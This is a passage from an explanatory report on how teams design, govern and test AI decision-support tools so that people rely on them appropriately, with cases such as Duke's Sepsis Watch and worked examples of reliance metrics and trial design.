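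| Explanation | Over-reliance | Vasconcelos and colleagues: over-reliance fell in large mazes; Bansal and colleagues: no overall gain on reviews or law questions | Reading time, and more acceptance of wrong answers |
| Judging first, waiting or output on request | Over-reliance | Buçinca and colleagues: people followed 48% of wrong suggestions instead of 64%, with no overall gain in accuracy | Time, complexity and probably some lost good advice |
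| Option to mute the tool | Over-reliance | Gor and colleagues: eight of nine teams gained points, by the researchers' estimate | Users may give up on a useful tool too early |
| Evidence for and against | Over-reliance | Le and colleagues: accuracy rose and reliance fell | Mental effort and slightly more under-reliance |
| Practice with feedback | Over-reliance and under-reliance | Gor and colleagues: wrong answers fell from 28% to 18%, without a comparison group | Training time and finding cases with known outcomes |
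| One-page label | Over-reliance and under-reliance | Sendak and colleagues: a design without a test of decisions | Updating it whenever the model changes |

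## How should the team and the organisation be arranged?

Most of the measures in the table need people from several professions. Before a ward tool can show a confidence score, a statistician has to calibrate it, a designer has to decide how it looks, and a nurse has to explain what she would do if the score were 40 per cent. These people often work in different departments or companies, and each may see the others' work only when it is finished.

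### Misunderstandings between disciplines

Some problems arise because specialists use the same word to mean different things. For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2021) interviewed 45 people at 28 organisations that build products with machine learning. Data scientists might say "performance" to mean the accuracy of a model's predictions, while many software engineers took it to mean how fast the system responded.

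"Validation" can cause more serious confusion. A machine-learning developer may use it to mean checking a model on held-back data while still adjusting the model. A doctor usually means evidence that the tool works on new patients, and a systems engineer means a check that the finished product does what its users need. A hospital manager who hears that a ward alert is "validated" may think somebody has tried it with nurses, when the developer has only compared a few versions of the model.

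People can also learn a term without being able to use it. For *How AI Developers Overcome Communication Challenges in a Multidisciplinary Team* (2021), Piorkowski, Park and colleagues interviewed four members of an IBM team that builds AI for other parts of the company. One, a strategy consultant, spent two or three days preparing three slides on precision (the share of alerts that are right) and recall (another name for sensitivity). His audience understood the terms better afterwards but still couldn't relate them to their business. A data scientist instead built a presentation around a case his clients cared about, and showed how the code identified what they called a "near match". He thought this had worked, but the researchers didn't interview the clients.

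#### Who joins too late

Whether an organisation starts with the model or the product determines which specialists contribute late. At 13 of the 28 organisations that Nahar and colleagues studied, developers built a model first and a product around it later. One such team's customers were fairly happy with the results but disliked how the system worked. Another 13 organisations started with a product and added a model, and their product teams could commit to unrealistic requirements if they didn't consult the model's developers. Unrealistic requirements also came up at an organisation that started with the model, where a project manager wanted to claim that the system had no false positives.

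The other two organisations developed the model and the product in parallel. They reported fewer problems, because data scientists could reject unrealistic requirements early. This is the study's closest thing to a comparison of arrangements, but two organisations are far too few to show that the arrangement caused the difference.

Even when developers received requirements, these rarely covered anything except accuracy and data security. Model teams often felt their responsibility ended when they delivered an accurate model, and at several organisations the product team hadn't planned to test the whole system either. Everyone could therefore do their job as they understood it without anyone checking what users did with the output.

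#### Showing unfinished work

Software teams usually divide their work so that nobody needs to know the details of anyone else's. Designers specify what appears on the screen, and engineers build it. In *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice*, Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022) argue that this division fails for AI because users' needs also affect the training data and the model. They interviewed 21 designers, engineers, data scientists and managers at 14 organisations. One designer said that designers had not been invited to the session where experts labelled the training data, so they "had to invite" themselves.

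Some teams worked around the division with what Subramonyam and colleagues call leaky abstractions, which are improvised documents or prototypes that reveal details one profession would normally hide from another. Data scientists gave domain experts a spreadsheet of the rules behind a system's recommendations, and the experts marked what they would change. An engineer annotated sketches of the screen to explain what the software would be doing at each point. In another project, a designer asked for software that recognised ten facial expressions. Early tests showed that three of these would work badly and that two nobody had requested would work well, so the designer could change the plan.

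Subramonyam and colleagues recommend that teams postpone detailed specifications until they have learned from such exchanges. This can be hard to arrange. One engineer said designers complained about joining late but were busy when he tried to involve them early. A manager thought it absurd to halt research until someone found a human need for it.

Closer collaboration also doesn't guarantee a better display. One team worked with domain experts to replace patients' percentage scores with "high", "medium" and "low", and users responded more positively. But those words hide differences between patients in the same category. A statistician and a clinician should set the category boundaries together, based on the harm each type of error would cause, then test whether the words improve decisions. The study offers good ideas for working together, but it relied on people's accounts of their own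 projects and did not measure the resulting products.

#### Teams that build on language models

When a tool uses a language model, a domain expert can change what the tool does by rewriting its prompt, which is a set of instructions in ordinary language. *LLARS* (2026) describes a shared platform where domain experts and developers write and test prompts together. Researchers use it to develop tools for online counselling. One project aimed to find the smallest model that could meet the quality requirements. Eleven models produced 253 subject lines, and five professionals and a language model rated every one.

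In interviews, six domain experts and three developers said that the platform saved considerable time. Experts also learned how to phrase a task by seeing the model's response immediately. The interviews provided no comparison with teams that lacked the platform, and a platform can save time without producing a tool that people rely on appropriately.

When a counsellor improves a prompt, they change a tool that a statistician may already have calibrated. The team therefore needs a rule about who can approve a new prompt for live use and which tests it must pass first.

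AI can also take over part of the development. *Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models* presents HACHI, in which an AI agent explores possible inputs for a prediction model and explains each step to a team of clinicians and AI specialists, who steer it. The designers want the clinicians and the agent to learn from each other. This could let clinicians influence choices that programmers used to make alone. It could also bring automation bias into the design stage if clinicians accept a plausible input without checking it and build it into a tool for their colleagues.

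### Who decides what

Even a team that communicates well still has to settle who makes each decision. The table compares the IBM team's arrangement with three others: the weather institute AI2ES, a sepsis alert at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, and crime predictions at the Dutch police.

| | Who builds the tool | Who brings its output to the decision-maker | Who decides what to do |
|---|---|---|---|
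| **IBM** | A central AI team, which then hands it over | The client team's software | The client team's staff |
| **AI2ES** | AI developers and weather scientists | Nobody: forecasters see it directly | Forecasters |
| **Duke** | Clinicians, statisticians and data scientists | Rapid response nurses | Emergency physicians |
| **Dutch police** | Data scientists | Intelligence officers | Police managers |

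#### Developers who explain their own tool

At IBM, developers were often the only people who could explain what a model was doing, and Piorkowski and colleagues observed that this gave them great influence over their clients' decisions. One data scientist wanted a presentation to inform managers about an improved algorithm and "get them excited about it". When users wouldn't rely on a system's predictions, another talked about persuading them, educating them or convincing them with proof.

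These aims are understandable for people who believe in their work, but users' doubts may be justified. A developer who treats doubt as a communication problem could persuade users to trust a flawed tool. The team also handed every project over to others to maintain, so its members were less likely to find out whether the confidence they had created was deserved.

#### Separate researchers within one institute

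AI2ES, the institute that McGovern directs, has different people study users and build the tools. The US National Science Foundation funded it in 2020. According to McGovern and colleagues, it brings together AI developers, atmospheric and ocean scientists, and social scientists, including risk communication specialists, and develops tools with forecasters and emergency managers. These users can try new products at a government testbed during severe weather and give the developers feedback.

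The risk-communication researchers led the work of collecting and analysing data for the forecaster interviews. Cains and colleagues state that the developers supplied material and explained technical points. The developers were also co-authors, so the research was separate from building the tools but not from the institute. An institute for trustworthy AI has some interest in finding its own products trustworthy, so an outside evaluator would provide a stronger check.

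One of the institute's applications supports a decision that several organisations make together. When shallow water on the Texas coast gets too cold, sea turtles become too sluggish to swim, and most die unless rescued. A neural network predicts these events, and public agencies use its forecasts to discuss with private companies when barges should stop. The first such stoppage was voluntary and took place in January 2010 with 48 hours' notice. Forecasts now reach 120 hours ahead. A group like this may catch a mistake that one person would miss, but its members may also all accept the same wrong forecast.

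McGovern and colleagues argue that funders need to support such teams. *The value of convergence research for developing trustworthy AI*, also from the institute, describes how the institute uses research on forecasters' judgements to develop its tools. Neither account compares those tools with ones that a conventional team built for the same task.

#### Nurses who carry the alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening complication of infection that is treatable but can be hard to diagnose. Duke's earlier alerts for deteriorating patients had worn staff out without improving outcomes. In October 2015, clinicians proposed another attempt. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how their proposal became Sepsis Watch, which went live in the emergency department in November 2018.

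The team designed the model and the workflow together, and worked hard to gather requirements before writing any code. Because emergency staff were tired of alerts, the clinicians chose rapid response nurses to receive them instead. These nurses work throughout the hospital and use Sepsis Watch on a tablet or phone. They call an emergency physician about every patient who meets the criteria for sepsis or has a high risk score. The senior physician must review the case independently before a patient joins the treatment list.

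Designers met the nurses repeatedly while developing the screen. The first version hid a patient for 12 hours after somebody pressed "snooze". The next version removed snooze and kept every patient on one of four lists, so staff were less likely to assume that a patient missing from the screen was safe.

Clinical leaders also set the model's priorities. They cared most about the share of alerts that were right, and would accept a model that was harder to interpret if it performed better. They reasoned that sepsis has many causes but treatment is largely the same whatever the cause. This was a clinical judgement, so clinicians were the right people to make it. But the choice probably left nurses less able to explain a patient's high score when a physician asked about it.

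Physicians didn't always welcome the nurses' calls. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, a talk with two members of the Duke team, describes how the tool upset established power relations and flows of information. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins call the work of making the tool fit "repair" and found that nurses did much of it. The nurses timed their calls for when they expected physicians to be receptive, and sometimes discussed several patients in one call to avoid seeming disruptive. HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through*, which relays reporting by STAT, adds that this work was emotionally difficult and took a toll on the nurses' well-being.

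The nurses' tact may have kept the system in use, but waiting for a good moment to call could delay treatment. A hospital that copies this arrangement should measure that delay and agree on when a nurse must call immediately.

Sendak and colleagues conclude that Duke successfully integrated the tool into routine care, but they were describing their own project, and Elish, who studied it as a researcher, was one of their co-authors. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* adds interviews with 15 physicians and nurses about the tool's usefulness, how the hospital introduced it and what it meant for staff. These sources explain how a hospital can get people to use an alert, but they do not compare Duke's arrangement with one that sends the same alerts directly to physicians.

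#### When the go-between takes over

A go-between who explains a tool's output to its users can gradually replace that output with personal judgement. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) reports a 31-month study of how the Dutch police used an algorithm that predicted crime. Intelligence officers had to explain the predictions to police managers without being able to see how the algorithm had produced them. At first the officers passed on the predictions, then they interpreted them, and eventually they substituted their own judgements.

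The officers may have been more accurate than the algorithm; the study did not test this. But a manager who receives such advice can't tell whether she is relying on a prediction or a colleague's opinion. The algorithm's past accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the advice, and there may be no record of how accurate the officer has been.

Duke's arrangement partly protects against this, because nurses have to discuss every high-risk patient and the physician can examine the patient before agreeing. A police manager can't check a predicted burglary in the same way, because it hasn't happened yet. Where a go-between is necessary, the decision-maker should be able to see the original output next to the go-between's interpretation, and the software should record any output the go-between leaves out.

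#### Sharing decisions during development

A team developing a tool to prevent hospital-acquired infections tried not to give any one discipline control. It asked its members for frequent feedback, repeatedly checked that they still shared goals and an understanding of the work, and let different members help steer it. This makes it easier for a nurse to challenge a data scientist's plan. But the team still has to agree who settles a dispute, for example when nurses want fewer false alarms and doctors want fewer missed patients.

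Disciplines can also share the decision about what to build. *Sketching AI Concepts with Capabilities and Examples* describes an intensive-care project whose team held two brainstorming workshops to find ideas that were clinically relevant and possible to build. The team had six specialists in human-computer interaction, six in data science and ten in healthcare. Only two of the 22 were nurses, while four were senior physicians. A team building a tool for nurses would need a larger share of nurses, because physicians may not know which tasks nurses find hardest.

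### What the organisation has to provide

Reviews tend to favour mixed teams. *Implementing AI in Hospitals to Achieve a Learning Health System* lists teams of clinicians, nurses, other users and data scientists among the factors that help hospitals adopt AI. Physicians in *The Perceived Influence of AI on the Craftsmanship of Physicians* also wanted developers, IT specialists and clinicians to work together early.

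But successful adoption and physicians' preferences don't show that a mixed team produces better decisions. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* found that studies of prediction models in clinical use differed too much in design, outcomes and setting to pool their results. None of the team studies described here randomly assigned projects to different arrangements. The case for each provision below therefore rests on interviews, case studies and an argument about what would go wrong without it.

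A team needs a written statement of what the tool is for and where it is unreliable. *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) recommends documents for the whole system and each of its parts, in words that every profession understands. The owner of each part should approve its document, and the team should track changes. For a ward alert, the statement would define the event the alert predicts, the patients it covers, its error rates and what a nurse should do when it fires. The statement would also list excluded uses. Duke's developers, for instance, did not train their model to detect sepsis in intensive care.

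Such a statement can prevent a research result from becoming a product by accident. *Development Process of a Clinical Decision Support System for Empiric Antibiotic Therapies* states that the work was a feasibility study, not the development of a tool for widespread clinical use. Several people whom Nahar and colleagues interviewed said that formal requirements had helped different professions understand one another, though nobody measured the effect.

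Someone other than the developers should evaluate the tool. Nahar and colleagues found that some model teams had no systematic way of testing their models, and that other teams became sceptical when they couldn't see the tests or results. Publishing the results would help, but developers can still choose measures that suit their product. The READIT team, for example, judged that its prototype had met its goals, although analysts who used the version with more features did not write better reports. An independent evaluator should choose the test cases, set the pass mark before seeing the results, and be free to report a failure.

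#### Time, ownership and the power to stop

Users need time to help, and their employer has to pay for that time. One data scientist wanted a week or two with somebody who understood the data, because misunderstandings were being built into the model. In another project, customers labelled data so poorly that the developers couldn't use it. An engineer told Subramonyam and colleagues that the customers hadn't known how the labels would be used, that the task had nothing to do with their own targets, and that they might have feared automation. A hospital that asks nurses to label cases or test a screen should therefore release them from other duties and explain what will happen to their work.

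Staff also need paid time to use the system once it is live. In the six months to the end of August 2018, Duke recorded 2,593 emergency visits by adults who had or developed sepsis, or about 14 a day. If nurses phoned about each of these patients and an equal number of false alarms, at five minutes a call, they would spend more than two hours a day on the phone, plus the time needed to review the other patients on the screen. A hospital that adds this work to a full shift should expect nurses to postpone or shorten some of the calls.

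After release, one named person should be responsible for the tool, with enough money and access to data to maintain it. A committee can supervise that person, but a nurse who notices a problem at night needs to know whom to call. Only 11 of the 28 organisations that Nahar and colleagues studied collected any data on how their systems performed in use. Organisations often hadn't planned this work or assigned anyone to it. When developers hand a model over and leave, as at IBM, the new owner also needs somebody who can explain or repair it.

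Somebody must also have the power to delay or withdraw the tool. Nineteen of the people Nahar and colleagues interviewed said machine learning made it hard to estimate how long a project would take. Some teams ran out of time and so released models they considered below standard. A manager who has promised a launch date is badly placed to resist this pressure. Somebody who doesn't depend on the launch should make the decision, using limits that the team wrote down beforehand.

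Before clinicians saw any output, Duke's team ran the model silently on live data to check that it and its connections worked. The end of such a period is a natural place to stop, and a hospital could require approval from a senior nurse and the independent evaluator before continuing. The hospital should also keep routine checks in place after release so that the ward can function without the tool. Otherwise, nobody will want to withdraw it.

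### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these provisions legally binding for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits, and some police risk assessments. An ordinary hail forecast is not on the list. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

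Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The provider must also enable them to remain aware that they may rely on the system too much, which the article calls automation bias.

Being aware of automation bias protects users only weakly. Flawed advice still misled the physicians in Pakistan after their AI course, and a provider could warn users about the bias on the first screen without changing how often they follow wrong outputs. A design team should therefore treat Article 14 of the EU AI Act as a minimum, and measure over-reliance even if the law doesn't specify a test for it.

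Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, tell the provider about risks and suspend use when a serious risk appears. "Support" could include time to check the output, though the article doesn't specify how much. It would be hard to argue that an agency meets the article's purpose if it tells caseworkers they may override a score but gives them two minutes per case.

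These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as decisions about benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many clinical tools as medical devices, but the law exempts some decision-support software. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Software for urgent decisions fits the exemption poorly, because a clinician may not have time for that review.

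Duke's team worked with regulatory officials to ensure that Sepsis Watch counted as decision support and not as a diagnostic device. Clinicians had to combine its output with other information before confirming a diagnosis. Another hospital can't assume that the same reasoning applies to its own tool. The 2022 version of the FDA's guidance on decision support software, published after Sepsis Watch went live, listed software that alerts clinicians to sepsis as an example of a device the agency regulates. The team should settle whether its tool is a regulated device while it is still designing the workflow, since the answer may depend on what clinicians can see and how long they have to review it.

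## How do teams test whether reliance is appropriate?

The EU's AI Act doesn't specify a test for over-reliance, so a team has to choose its own. The quickest is a trust questionnaire, which users can fill in within minutes, but it can't measure whether they rely on the right outputs.

### What trust questionnaires measure

The most popular trust questionnaire comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a report for the US Air Force. Users rate 12 statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system", and researchers often combine the ratings into a single score from distrust to trust.

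The scale has known weaknesses. Its developers tested single words but may never have tested the statements that make up the final scale, according to a database of human-robot interaction scales at George Mason University. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, found that the scale is skewed towards positive ratings. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, had 1,485 people watch and rate interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The answers didn't fit a single scale from distrust to trust, and fitted better when the researchers treated trust and distrust separately. A nurse could find an alert useful and still be suspicious of it, and a combined score would hide this.

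Chancey, Handley and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, measured trust using a scale with separate parts for performance, process and purpose, the three bases of trust that Lee and See described. They propose that trust affects what operators do only when the operators have a clear choice and something to lose. If so, ratings from a demonstration where nothing is at stake may be a poor guide to behaviour on a ward. Chancey and colleagues also distinguish trusting a system's alerts from trusting that no alert means no problem, and a single overall score combines the two.

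Even a flawless questionnaire measures only how much users trust a tool, not whether the tool deserves it. If a redesign raises nurses' average trust rating from 4.5 to 5.5 out of 7, the team can't tell whether the nurses have stopped underrating a good tool or started overrating a mediocre one. A team can learn a little more by showing people a good and a bad version and checking whether they rate the good one higher. But a rating given at the end of a session covers every output, so it doesn't show which ones the user trusted.

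Users' ratings of how much they rely on an AI system are somewhat related to their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the AI followed its advice more often (r = 0.425). Reported reliance accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation between participants in how often they followed advice. People who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less. A team that favours designs with higher reliance ratings might therefore choose one that discourages users from looking at the evidence.

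### Counting what users do

To find out whether an output changed a user's mind, a team has to know what she thought before she saw it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have users decide, see the output, and then decide again. They count only the cases in which user and model disagree at first and one of them is right. When the two already agree, nobody can tell whether the user relied on the model or on herself. They define two measures:

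relative AI reliance = cases where the user switches to the model's right answer ÷ cases where only the model was right at first

relative self-reliance = cases where the user keeps her own right answer ÷ cases where only the user was right at first

Suppose a nurse judges 100 patients, answering yes or no to whether each is deteriorating.

| First answers | Cases | What the nurse does | Right in the end |
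|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | Keeps her answer | 60 |
| Only the model right | 20 | Adopts the model's answer in 12 | 12 |
| Only the nurse right | 10 | Keeps her own answer in 6 | 6 |
| Neither right | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is 12 out of 20 and her relative self-reliance is 6 out of 10, or 60 per cent each. She gets 78 cases right, which is more than the 70 she would have got right alone but fewer than the 80 she would have got right by always accepting the model's answer. If she had chosen correctly in every disagreement, she would have got 90 right.

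The same nurse looks quite different on other common measures. Her final answer matches the model's in 86 cases, which a manager might take for very high reliance, although in 70 of those she had agreed with the model from the start. Many researchers define over-reliance as the share of wrong outputs that users end up agreeing with. Her rate is then 14 out of 20, or 70 per cent, because it includes the ten cases where she had made the same mistake herself. Her under-reliance, the share of right outputs that she rejects, is only 8 out of 80. These two rates make her appear to follow the model far too readily, but she would have done better by following it every time.

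Readers of such studies therefore have to check what each percentage is a percentage of. Gor and colleagues, for example, reported over-reliance among their quiz teams as 1.7 per cent of the cases where the players had been right at first. Calculated that way, the nurse's over-reliance would be 4 out of 70, or less than 6 per cent.

#### How researchers measure reliance now

Researchers have not settled on one definition of appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments published since 2018 that measured it by what people did. Ten used the traditional definition, under which users should end up agreeing with right outputs and disagreeing with wrong ones, whatever they thought beforehand. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The remaining two assessed whether the technology's influence on the user had been beneficial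 or harmful, which also covers cases where user and model agree.

Final accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 of the 22 studies. In at least part of the study, 20 had people decide before they saw the AI's advice, and this has become standard. But 20 used novices as participants, and seven used a simulated AI. Raees and Papangelis add that most studies measure isolated interactions, so they reveal little about how reliance develops with use.

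Schemmer and colleagues' two measures are most useful as a pair, because a change in display can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to switch to a right answer than explanations that listed important features did. But compared with no explanation, they made people less likely to keep their own answer when it was right. A single combined score can hide this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points with one kind of advice and 3.8 with another. Yet people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent) as without them (40.0 per cent), so the explanations hadn't helped them detect errors.

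Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people, who judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 29.6 to 38.9 per cent, though the increase was borderline significant (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance changed little, from 71.9 to 69.5 per cent. The average trust rating was 4.45 without highlights and 4.40 with them, so a team using only the trust questionnaire would have concluded that the highlights had no effect.

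### The wrong rate or the wrong cases?

The nurse in the example could have got 12 more cases right. She may need to follow the model more often, or she may need help to see which outputs are wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to separate the two problems.

Teams treat each decision as a choice between the user's own answer and the model's. The user's reliance level is how often she picks the model's answer when the two differ. One nurse did this in 16 of 30 disagreements. The model was right in 20 of the 30, so with perfect judgement she would have picked its answer 20 times.

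| Score | How to calculate it | Cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The better of always following the model and never following it | 80 |
| Benchmark | The best choice in every disagreement | 90 |
| Best score at her own rate | Following the model 16 times, always when it is right | 86 |
| Actual score | What she did | 78 |

Guo and colleagues divide her shortfall into two losses, both as a share of the 10 cases that separate the benchmark from the baseline:

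reliance loss = (90 − 86) ÷ 10 = 0.4

discrimination loss = (86 − 78) ÷ 10 = 0.8

Reliance loss comes from following the model too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Here, discrimination loss is twice as large. If a manager persuaded the nurse to accept four more outputs, chosen at random from the 14 she had rejected, she would follow the model at the right rate, but her expected score would rise by only about half a case. She would gain much more from a display or training that showed her where the model tends to fail.

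The benchmark of 90 may be too high because it assumes that the nurse could always tell which of the two answers was right. If the 20 cases where only the model was right looked exactly like the 10 where only she was, she could do no better than follow the model every time and get 80. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower benchmark by grouping similar cases and finding which answer works better in each group. The score a well-informed user could reach lies between the two. The traditional definition of appropriate reliance, which Fok and Weld describe in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), can also be unfair to users because it judges them with hindsight.

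Guo and colleagues reanalysed data from three published experiments and found something in each that the original analysis had missed. In one of them, Bansal and colleagues had tested people on law school admission questions and suspected that explanations failed to improve accuracy because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow the AI too often, but the reanalysis showed that nearly all the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

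In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even perfect use of their judgement would have added almost nothing. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether people and AI complement each other. A team can avoid this by calculating the baseline and benchmark before it recruits participants. In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer followed it at a more appropriate rate than those who saw it immediately, but they were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

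The framework assumes that users form their own view before looking at the output, so it doesn't describe people who ignore the tool or accept its answer without thinking. It also assumes that users choose between two answers, and doesn't yet work for a pathologist who raises her own estimate from 20 to 30 per cent after seeing the tool's estimate of 40.

#### When one error does more harm

So far a missed patient has counted the same as a false alarm. Guo and colleagues measure losses in payoffs, so a team can weight the two errors differently. Suppose missing a patient does nine times as much harm as a needless visit, and the 30 disagreements look like this.

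| Disagreement | Patients | Deteriorating |
|---|---|---|
| The model raises an alert and the nurse isn't worried | 10 | 5 |
| The nurse is worried and there is no alert | 20 | 5 |

A nurse who always follows her own judgment misses 5 of these patients and makes 15 needless visits, for a harm of 60. If she always follows the model, she misses 5 and makes 5 needless visits, for a harm of 50. If she visits whenever she is worried or the model flags a patient, she misses nobody and makes 20 needless visits, for a harm of 20.

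This last policy is by far the best of the three, but it scores poorly on the usual measures. Its accuracy over all 100 patients is 70 per cent, below the model's 80. Its relative AI reliance is 25 per cent and its relative self-reliance is 50 per cent, both worse than the nurse's in the first example. Yet that nurse, with an accuracy of 78 per cent, did more than twice as much harm (44) if her mistakes were spread evenly over the two kinds of disagreement. Clinicians should therefore agree on the relative harm of each error before the test, and the team should report the harm alongside the percentages.

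### From a silent trial to live use

Some tests put patients at more risk than others, so it makes sense to begin with the safest, a silent trial like the one at Duke. The software runs on live data and records its outputs, but users don't see them. If nurses also record their own judgement of a sample of patients, the trial can do more than check the software. The team can use the nurses' and the model's answers for the same cases to fill in the first two columns of the 100-case table before the tool has influenced anybody.

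Comparing nurses' judgments with the model's in a silent trial, where nurses don't see the outputs, tells the team whether the tool is worth showing. If there are hardly any cases where only the model is right, it will add little to what nurses know. If there are hardly any where only the nurses are right, their review will catch few of its errors. A silent trial can't reveal how nurses will respond to the outputs, and its outcomes need careful interpretation, because a patient whom the model flagged may have recovered thanks to treatment the ward gave anyway.

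#### Simulations with planted errors

The next step is a simulation in which professionals use the tool to work through realistic cases, including some where the team knows the tool's output is wrong. These errors should preferably come from the silent trial, because invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than the model's real ones.

Researchers like to include many AI errors in a test, since each wrong output yields one observation of over-reliance, but doing so can change how much people should rely on the AI. Schemmer and colleagues had an AI that was 86 per cent accurate, but they selected the reviews so that it was right on only half of those they showed. Participants alone were right about 55 per cent of the time. If their errors and the AI's were independent, someone who could not tell good advice from bad would have done slightly better to ignore the AI in every disagreement.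 The low relative AI reliance that the researchers describe as under-reliance may therefore have been reasonable in that sample, and it is a poor guide to how people would treat the AI at its usual accuracy.

A test with a realistic error rate requires more participants. If a tool is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and each nurse can judge 40 patients in a session, each nurse will see two errors. Thirty nurses then provide 60 observations. If they follow 24 of the wrong outputs, the estimated rate of following wrong outputs is 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 28 to 52. The true uncertainty is larger because two responses from the same nurse tend to be alike. The team would need about four times as many nurses to halve the width of the interval.

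A hospital that can't spare enough nurses for a test with few errors could plant more of them, but the result would only show whether nurses can detect errors at all. A separate test would have to check whether they still look for errors after a long run of correct outputs. For example, researchers could give every nurse a single wrong output late in the session and analyse only the responses to it. They should tell participants about the planted errors afterwards, so that nobody returns to the ward with false beliefs about the tool.

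#### Small live studies

Nurses may rely on a tool differently in a simulation because they know that no real patient is at risk. A staged live study therefore introduces the tool to a few users, perhaps on one ward, with the usual checks still in place. The team extends it to more wards only if the results stay within limits set beforehand.

DECIDE-AI, a guideline that Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues published in 2022, is a checklist for reporting studies of clinical tools at this stage. It doesn't prescribe a study design or a pass mark. Researchers who follow it describe the users and their training, any errors and harms, and the results of a human-factors evaluation. They also report how far users agreed with the system, why users departed from it, and whether it changed their minds. A team that reads the checklist before the study will know what to record.

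The team can easily log agreement in live work, but first judgements are harder to collect because asking for them slows every decision. The team could ask for them on a random sample of cases, say one in ten, and calculate the two reliance measures from those. Asking may make nurses think harder, so the team should check whether they decide differently on the sampled cases. A small live study can uncover dangerous problems, but it will have too few patients to show whether the tool improves their health.

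#### Randomised trials

To find out whether a tool improves outcomes, the team needs to compare similar patients with and without it. Comparing patients whose nurse followed the tool's alert with patients whose nurse ignored it doesn't work, because nurses may follow alerts mainly for patients who look ill, or ignore them mainly when the ward is too busy for anyone to get good care. A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance decides who gets the tool.

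The team has to choose what to randomise. If it randomises patients, the same nurse sees alerts for some of them and not for others, and what she learns from the alerts may change how she treats the rest. Randomising whole wards prevents most of this but makes the trial less informative, because patients on one ward resemble each other. The effective number of patients is roughly

total patients ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

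where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ measures how alike patients on the same ward are. With 20 wards of 100 patients and a ρ of 0.02, 2,000 patients provide only as much information as about 670 independent ones.

Comparing "tool" with "no tool" also can't show whether a particular display or training course helped. To find that out, the team should give some wards the plain tool and others the tool with the new display or training. A log of the tool's outputs and the nurses' decisions is worth keeping in every group with the tool. If outcomes don't improve, it can help the team work out whether the model was wrong, the nurses didn't follow it, or the treatment they gave made no difference.

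### When the decision hides the outcome

In some work, nobody can tell whether a decision was right, even afterward. A judge who detains a defendant before trial never learns whether he would have stayed out of trouble if released. The reliance measures require the right answer for every case, but here it is missing for all the defendants who were detained.

In an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge received a defendant's Public Safety Assessment score in randomly chosen cases and decided the others without it. The score uses age and criminal history to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new crime. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that giving the judge the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards.

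*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) showed how to compare the two groups' errors even though many outcomes are missing. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the judge releases or detains each of 1,000 defendants per group.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 750 |
| Released and arrested again | 140 | 145 |
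| Released and not arrested again | 560 | 605 |

The first kind of error is releasing someone who is arrested again. The researchers can observe these errors, and there were five more with the score. The second is detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble. To count these, the researchers would need to know F, the number of the 1,000 who would have stayed out of trouble if the judge had released everybody. There were F − 560 needless detentions without the score and F − 605 with it. Because chance decided who was in which group, F is about the same in both and cancels out when they subtract one count from the other. The score therefore prevented about 45 needless detentions.

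That is worth five more arrests unless an arrest does more than nine times as much harm as a needless detention. The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. Because it measures a difference between groups, it can't show whether the judge was right about any particular defendant, so it doesn't provide the two reliance measures.

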